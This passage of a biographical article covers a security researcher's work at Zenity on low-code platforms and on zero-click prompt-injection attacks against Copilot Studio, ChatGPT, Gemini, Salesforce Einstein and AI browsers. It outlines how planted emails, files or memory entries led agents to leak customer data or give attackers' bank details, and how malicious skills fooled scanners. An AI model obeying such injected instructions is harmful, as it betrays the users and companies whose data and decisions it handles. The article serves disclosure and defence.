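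Fortune (2018) reported that the security firm Checkmarx had found that Tinder did not encrypt users' photos in transit. Someone on the same Wi-Fi network could see the photos, insert others, and work out which way the user swiped. Checkmarx said it had notified Tinder, but Fortune described the flaw as current. Users could not fix the app themselves. The news gave them a reason to avoid using it on public Wi-Fi, but snoops could also learn from it what to look for.

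How much publication helps attackers therefore depends on who has to install the fix. The taxi company could have protected all its customers at once by changing its own website, and the airport needed only to set a password. Publishing after such repairs carries little danger. The objection to publishing is strong when the fix has to be installed on millions of separate computers. Keeping quiet is also risky, particularly with flaws as simple as the café's, which a thief could have found as quickly as Raz did.

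The 2018 account did not name the companies, which made it safer to publish, especially if any of the flaws were still unfixed. But without the names, customers of the café and the taxi service could not follow Raz's advice to take their business elsewhere.

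## Research at Zenity on low-code platforms and AI assistants

At Zenity, Raz moved from testing services that companies offer their customers to testing software that employees build for themselves. On a low-code platform, someone in finance or human resources can build an application, connect it to company data and share it with colleagues. Professional programmers usually need a security team to approve their work, but employees who build their own applications often don't. *Low Code High Risk*, a 2022 talk by Michael Bargury, cited surveys in which most business applications came from outside the IT department. Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, did much of the research Raz presented.

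Headlines from CTech, an Israeli technology news site, show how Zenity's focus changed. The company raised $5 million in 2021 and $16.5 million in September 2023 to secure low-code applications. When it raised $38 million in October 2024, CTech's headline was about protecting AI copilots, and by August 2026 the site was calling Zenity an AI agent security startup.

Research on AI assistants overlaps with research on low-code platforms, since employees can build AI agents on these platforms too, using similar connections to company data. The main difference is that a language model now chooses the actions, such as sending an email or updating a customer's record, and may base its choice on text written by a stranger.

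Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, placing text in material that a language model reads so that the model treats it as instructions. The model receives both its owner's instructions and this material as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Microsoft warns that such hidden instructions can steer an agent's use of its tools or alter its memory. Prompt injection also makes zero-click attacks easier. These require no action by the victim, unlike ordinary phishing, which needs someone to open a link or attachment.

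Zenity sells protection against such attacks. Gordon (2026), in *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million Norwest-led round*, reported that the company's product monitors what agents do and can block or alter actions that depart from an agent's purpose. Zenity had 230 employees when it raised that round in August 2026.

Zenity therefore has a commercial interest in alarming findings. In a job advertisement, Zenity credits its AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their flaws, with "positioning the company as a security thought leader". Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $125 Million* used the team's zero-click research to promote the company. Microsoft also has a stake in Zenity through its venture fund M12, although all three talks described below feature Microsoft products. The vendors' fixes and bounty payments are good evidence that the flaws were real, but Zenity's claims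 about how common or dangerous they are warrant more caution.

### Power Automate

Raz joined Zenity in July 2023 and spoke about Power Automate at DefCamp later that year. The conference's page for the talk is undated, but the year appears on the slides.

Power Automate, a low-code tool that comes with Windows 11, can repeat a person's clicks and keystrokes. Companies use it to move data between programs that aren't otherwise connected. An employee builds an automation, and Microsoft's cloud sends it to the chosen computers, runs it and reports the result. Malware operators need much the same service, and according to DefCamp's abstract, they could get it using only Microsoft's own signed programs and Office cloud services. Security software tends to trust both, so the attack would look like ordinary office work.

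*Wolves in Windows Clothing* (Bargury, 2023), the slides Raz presented, traced the problem to a computer's ability to register with another tenant. A tenant is a customer's separate area in Microsoft's cloud. An intruder could use this ability to put a company's computer under the control of an outside account, then run programs on it, copy its files and collect login credentials through the browser. The demonstrations included ransomware made entirely from Power Automate's ordinary building blocks. Sample output from the attack tool showed that it had found 71,892 files and processed 70,497.

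The attack was a way to work unnoticed after a break-in. As TechSpot's *Security researchers successfully hijack Windows 11's Power Automate tool* explained, the attacker must already have access to the computer or its network. Registering the computer also required administrator rights.

Microsoft first responded in September 2022 that this was not an issue. According to Zenity, Microsoft said that users needed to update their systems and that antivirus software would detect the attack. In 2023, Microsoft restricted which tenants a computer could join. Bargury's slides date this fix to May 4, but Zenity described it as just released about seven months after Bargury's August 2022 talk on the subject, or around March.

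In August 2023 Microsoft acknowledged the finding but refused to give it a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It classed the finding as "defense in depth", meaning an extra layer of protection behind the main ones. This was reasonable, since an intruder with administrator rights can usually install other malware. But many companies use CVEs to decide which updates are urgent, and versions of the desktop program before 2.24 remained vulnerable. Computers outside a company's central directory, such as home PCs, and those with certain insecure settings also remained vulnerable.

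In his slides, Bargury advised companies to watch for computers registering with Power Automate, especially with outside tenants, and to review the automations their staff already use. Zenity also recommended removing local administrator rights from ordinary users, who could otherwise get around Microsoft's restrictions.

The title slide names Bargury as author and Raz as presenter. Bargury had presented *No-Code Malware*, a talk with nearly the same abstract, at DEF CON in 2022, before Raz joined Zenity.

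### Copilot Studio and "rogue by design"

Raz gave a 30-minute talk on Microsoft Copilot on October 24, 2024, according to hack.lu's programme. It mostly covered Copilot Studio, a no-code platform on which Microsoft's customers build their own assistants. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Raz (2024) called Copilot "rogue by design" and blamed a combination of insecure defaults, over-permissive plugins and wishful thinking about design.

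His outline listed several unsafe defaults. Anyone on the internet could reach a new bot without logging in, and everyone in the organisation had access to it. A maker could set up a login that the bot didn't enforce. The bot could also share its maker's identity with its users. If a finance employee connected a bot to the payroll system through their own account, a stranger who found the bot could ask it for anything that employee was allowed to see.

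Other weaknesses came from how the platform handled data. It offered more than 1,500 connectors to data sources. A bot could read a document marked as sensitive and repeat the contents without the marking, so software that relies on such labels to stop leaks would miss them. There was also no way to distinguish the bot's activity from its user's.

Zenity wrote CopilotHunter, a tool to find and question bots that were open to the public. According to the abstract, the findings would come from "thousands of accessible bots" and include sensitive data and corporate credentials. In August 2025, *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter post by Zenity's researchers, gave the number of agents found as more than 3,500. Neither source gives the number that leaked anything or the total number in use. Companies deliberately make some bots public to serve customers, so the agents counted were reachable but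 not necessarily unsafe.

Microsoft's defenders could reply that customers had misconfigured their bots, and slides by Bargury (2024) for a Black Hat talk two months before Raz's partly support this. By then, new bots required a login through Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, so a maker had to change a setting to open one to the public. The maker also chose whether the bot would use the maker's own login. Raz's outline still listed open access as the default, perhaps because he had submitted it months earlier.

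But the same slides show that customers were not solely to blame. Bargury noted that the Teams login "wasn't always the default" and that the interface practically encouraged makers to change it. Confirmation before potentially destructive actions was off by default. Microsoft offered the platform to people with no security training, many of whom could be expected to accept the default settings.

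The best evidence against the reply is a later test of an agent built the way Microsoft recommended. Sharbat (2025) described in *A Copilot Studio Story* how Zenity made a simplified copy of a customer service agent that Microsoft had publicised as an example of the consultancy McKinsey's work. The agent read all the email sent to a public address. An email from an outsider could make it reveal its data sources and tools, and in a later demonstration it disclosed the company's whole customer database. Zenity attacked its own copy, so McKinsey's data was not at risk.

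Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* gives February 21, 2025 as the date of the report to Microsoft. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March, issued a fix on April 24 and paid a bounty, which it would be unlikely to do for a customer's mistake.

"Rogue" is still misleading because it implies defiance, but these bots followed whatever instructions they received, using access that their makers and Microsoft had given them. "Insecure by default" would have been fair for the earlier settings. "Insecure by design" fits prompt injection better, since changing the login settings does not stop a model from treating data as instructions.

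Besides correcting the settings, Raz recommended keeping instructions separate from data, giving the AI less power, and preventing one user's session from acting on behalf of another user. Separating instructions from data is the hardest with current language models. Limiting the AI's power is easier because the company can remove a connection or a permission without changing the model.

### The zero-click attacks

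By August 2025, many AI assistants could carry out tasks as well as answer questions. On August 9, at WHY2025, Raz presented attacks on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Einstein and custom agents. His talk, *0click Enterprise compromise* (2025), was billed as showing complete attacks, from first access to data theft, by an outsider with no credentials. Some required one bad click by the victim, and others required none.

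*Pwn the Enterprise* describes the access gained in each case, and SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* adds replies from Google and Salesforce.

| Product | Access the attacker gained | Zenity's label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT connected to Google Drive | The victim's Drive files, and control of current and future chats | Zero-click | OpenAI blocked the attack and paid $1,111 |
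| Copilot Studio agents that deal with the internet | The agent's data and tools | Zero-click | Microsoft blocked the attack and paid $8,000 |
| Salesforce Einstein, with certain actions enabled | The power to change customers' contact details | Zero-click | Salesforce said it had fixed the flaw on July 11, 2025 |
| Google Gemini | Control of the answers the user saw | One-click | Google said it had deployed defences that fix this type of issue |
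| Microsoft Copilot | Control of the answers the user saw | One-click | Zenity said its 2024 attacks still worked |

These results are serious even where the attacker controlled only the assistant's answers. In one demonstration, a user asked Gemini for a supplier's bank details and got the attacker's instead. In the ChatGPT attack, text planted in the assistant's memory could influence its advice in later conversations.

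"Zero-click" describes some of these attacks only loosely. The Copilot Studio agent responded to incoming email by itself, so nobody at the victim's company had to do anything. But SecurityWeek reported that the ChatGPT attack began when the victim asked the assistant to process the planted file, and the Einstein attack needed a salesperson to ask about customer cases. *Pwn the Enterprise* used the label for attacks that users have no practical way to prevent, which is a useful category because training staff to spot suspicious links would not help.

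Zenity and the vendors disagreed about the fixes. Zenity told SecurityWeek that vendors had marked every flaw except those in ChatGPT and Copilot Studio as "won't fix", but Salesforce said it had made its repair just over four weeks before the talk at WHY2025. Both could have been honest, because Salesforce had closed Zenity's report without giving a repair date, and Zenity may not have known about the fix.

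Google added that prompt injection was mostly a subject of academic research and that attackers rarely used it. The maker of Cursor, an AI programming tool that Zenity also attacked, called the problem a known issue and advised users to connect the tool only to trusted content. That advice makes customers responsible for preventing attacks, as the misconfiguration argument does for Copilot Studio.

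The abstract for Raz's talk described prompt injection as a problem to manage, not a bug that could be fixed. The talk offered defenders the GenAI Attack Matrix, Zenity's catalogue of attack methods, to help them recognise attacks and choose protections. In March 2025, MITRE added eight techniques and four subtechniques from Zenity's work to its catalogue of attacks on AI.

Zenity's researchers also distinguished between soft and hard boundaries. Training a model to refuse suspicious instructions creates a soft boundary, because a differently worded attack may still get through. A hard boundary is a limit in ordinary program code. For example, a company could prevent an assistant from sending anything outside the company after it has read an outsider's email. An attack might still fool the model, but the model could not send company data out. However, the assistant could no longer do some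 useful work, such as answering that email.

### Whether the weaknesses persist

The problem continued after the fixes of 2025. In the ChatGPT and Copilot Studio cases, Zenity said only that the particular injection no longer worked. Zenity Labs' *Security Research* lists a later zero-click data theft from Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents, and Zenity Labs' *Security Research from the AI Agent Frontier* includes an attack on a newer Copilot Studio feature.

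In August 2026 Zenity presented zero-click attacks on AI browsers, which can open pages and act on them for the user. According to OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), the vulnerable products came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. The OECD entry summarises Zenity's findings without independently confirming them. LABScon's *Michael Bargury* (2026) attributes the weaknesses to "design choices, not vulnerabilities". This extends Raz's complaint about Copilot to much of the industry.

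Google's argument that attackers rarely use these methods has weakened. Zenity's *Black Hat USA* describes a network of hundreds of decoy AI servers and agents that attracted real attackers, who stole computing power and tried to run code and steal secrets. Most of this activity differs from hijacking an employee's assistant through an email. The page also reports hundreds of malicious "skills", add-ons for AI agents, among tens of thousands Zenity tested. These are closer to the attacks Raz presented, because some used plain-language instructions to deceive the scanners meant to catch them.

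Most of this evidence comes from Zenity, but others share the concern. Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* (2026) reported warnings in September that agents had become the latest insider threat. Raz had already described Copilot as an insider who helps the competition in the abstract for his 2024 talk.

### Raz's part in the research

Zenity's announcement of the zero-click research (Zenity Labs, 2025) lists Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat as its presenters at Black Hat on August 6, three days before Raz's talk. The abstract for the Black Hat talk in Thinkst's *AI Enterprise Compromise* (2025) is almost the same as the abstract for Raz's. Raz also gave a talk at the Finnish conference Disobey (Raz, 2025) with the same title as Bargury's 2024 Black Hat talk, "Living off Microsoft Copilot". Zenity's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* credits three of the demonstrations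 to Sharbat and Gal Malka.

Raz's role in the research behind the hack.lu talk is less clear. He was the only speaker listed, but the subject and the scanning tool match Bargury's Black Hat talk of that summer. He may have contributed to the analysis, and as VP of Research he probably managed some of the people involved. He is not credited with finding a flaw in any of the credits published with these projects, so the safest description of his role is presenter.

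Zenity's researchers seem to share talks routinely. LABScon lists Bargury as the speaker for the browser research, and Raz has published Spanish versions of the browser and zero-click talks, including his slides from Ekoparty 2026. Those slides make it more likely that he was still with the company that year. Presenting to new audiences in another language fits his long record of teaching.

The essay *AI Agents*, which Zenity Labs published on February 7, 2025, is more clearly Raz's own work. In it he worried that people start to think of chatbots as persons and then trust them too much. He described a friend who asked students to summarise an essay and forbade them to use ChatGPT. The friend hid an instruction in the text, in effect a harmless prompt injection, telling the model to include an absurd word as a main point. Every paper that came back contained the word. Raz took this as proof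 that people don't check what AI gives them, but it is a second-hand story about one class of unknown size.

The essay is the closest Raz has come to a published view on AI risk beyond enterprise security, and it deals with bias, misplaced trust and accountability, not with AI systems escaping human control. He quoted IBM's argument, from a 1979 slide, that computers must never make management decisions because nobody can hold them accountable. In his own example, many systems record an agent's actions as though the user had taken them, so an employee could be blamed for something the agent did, and investigators might be unable to show that the agent did it.
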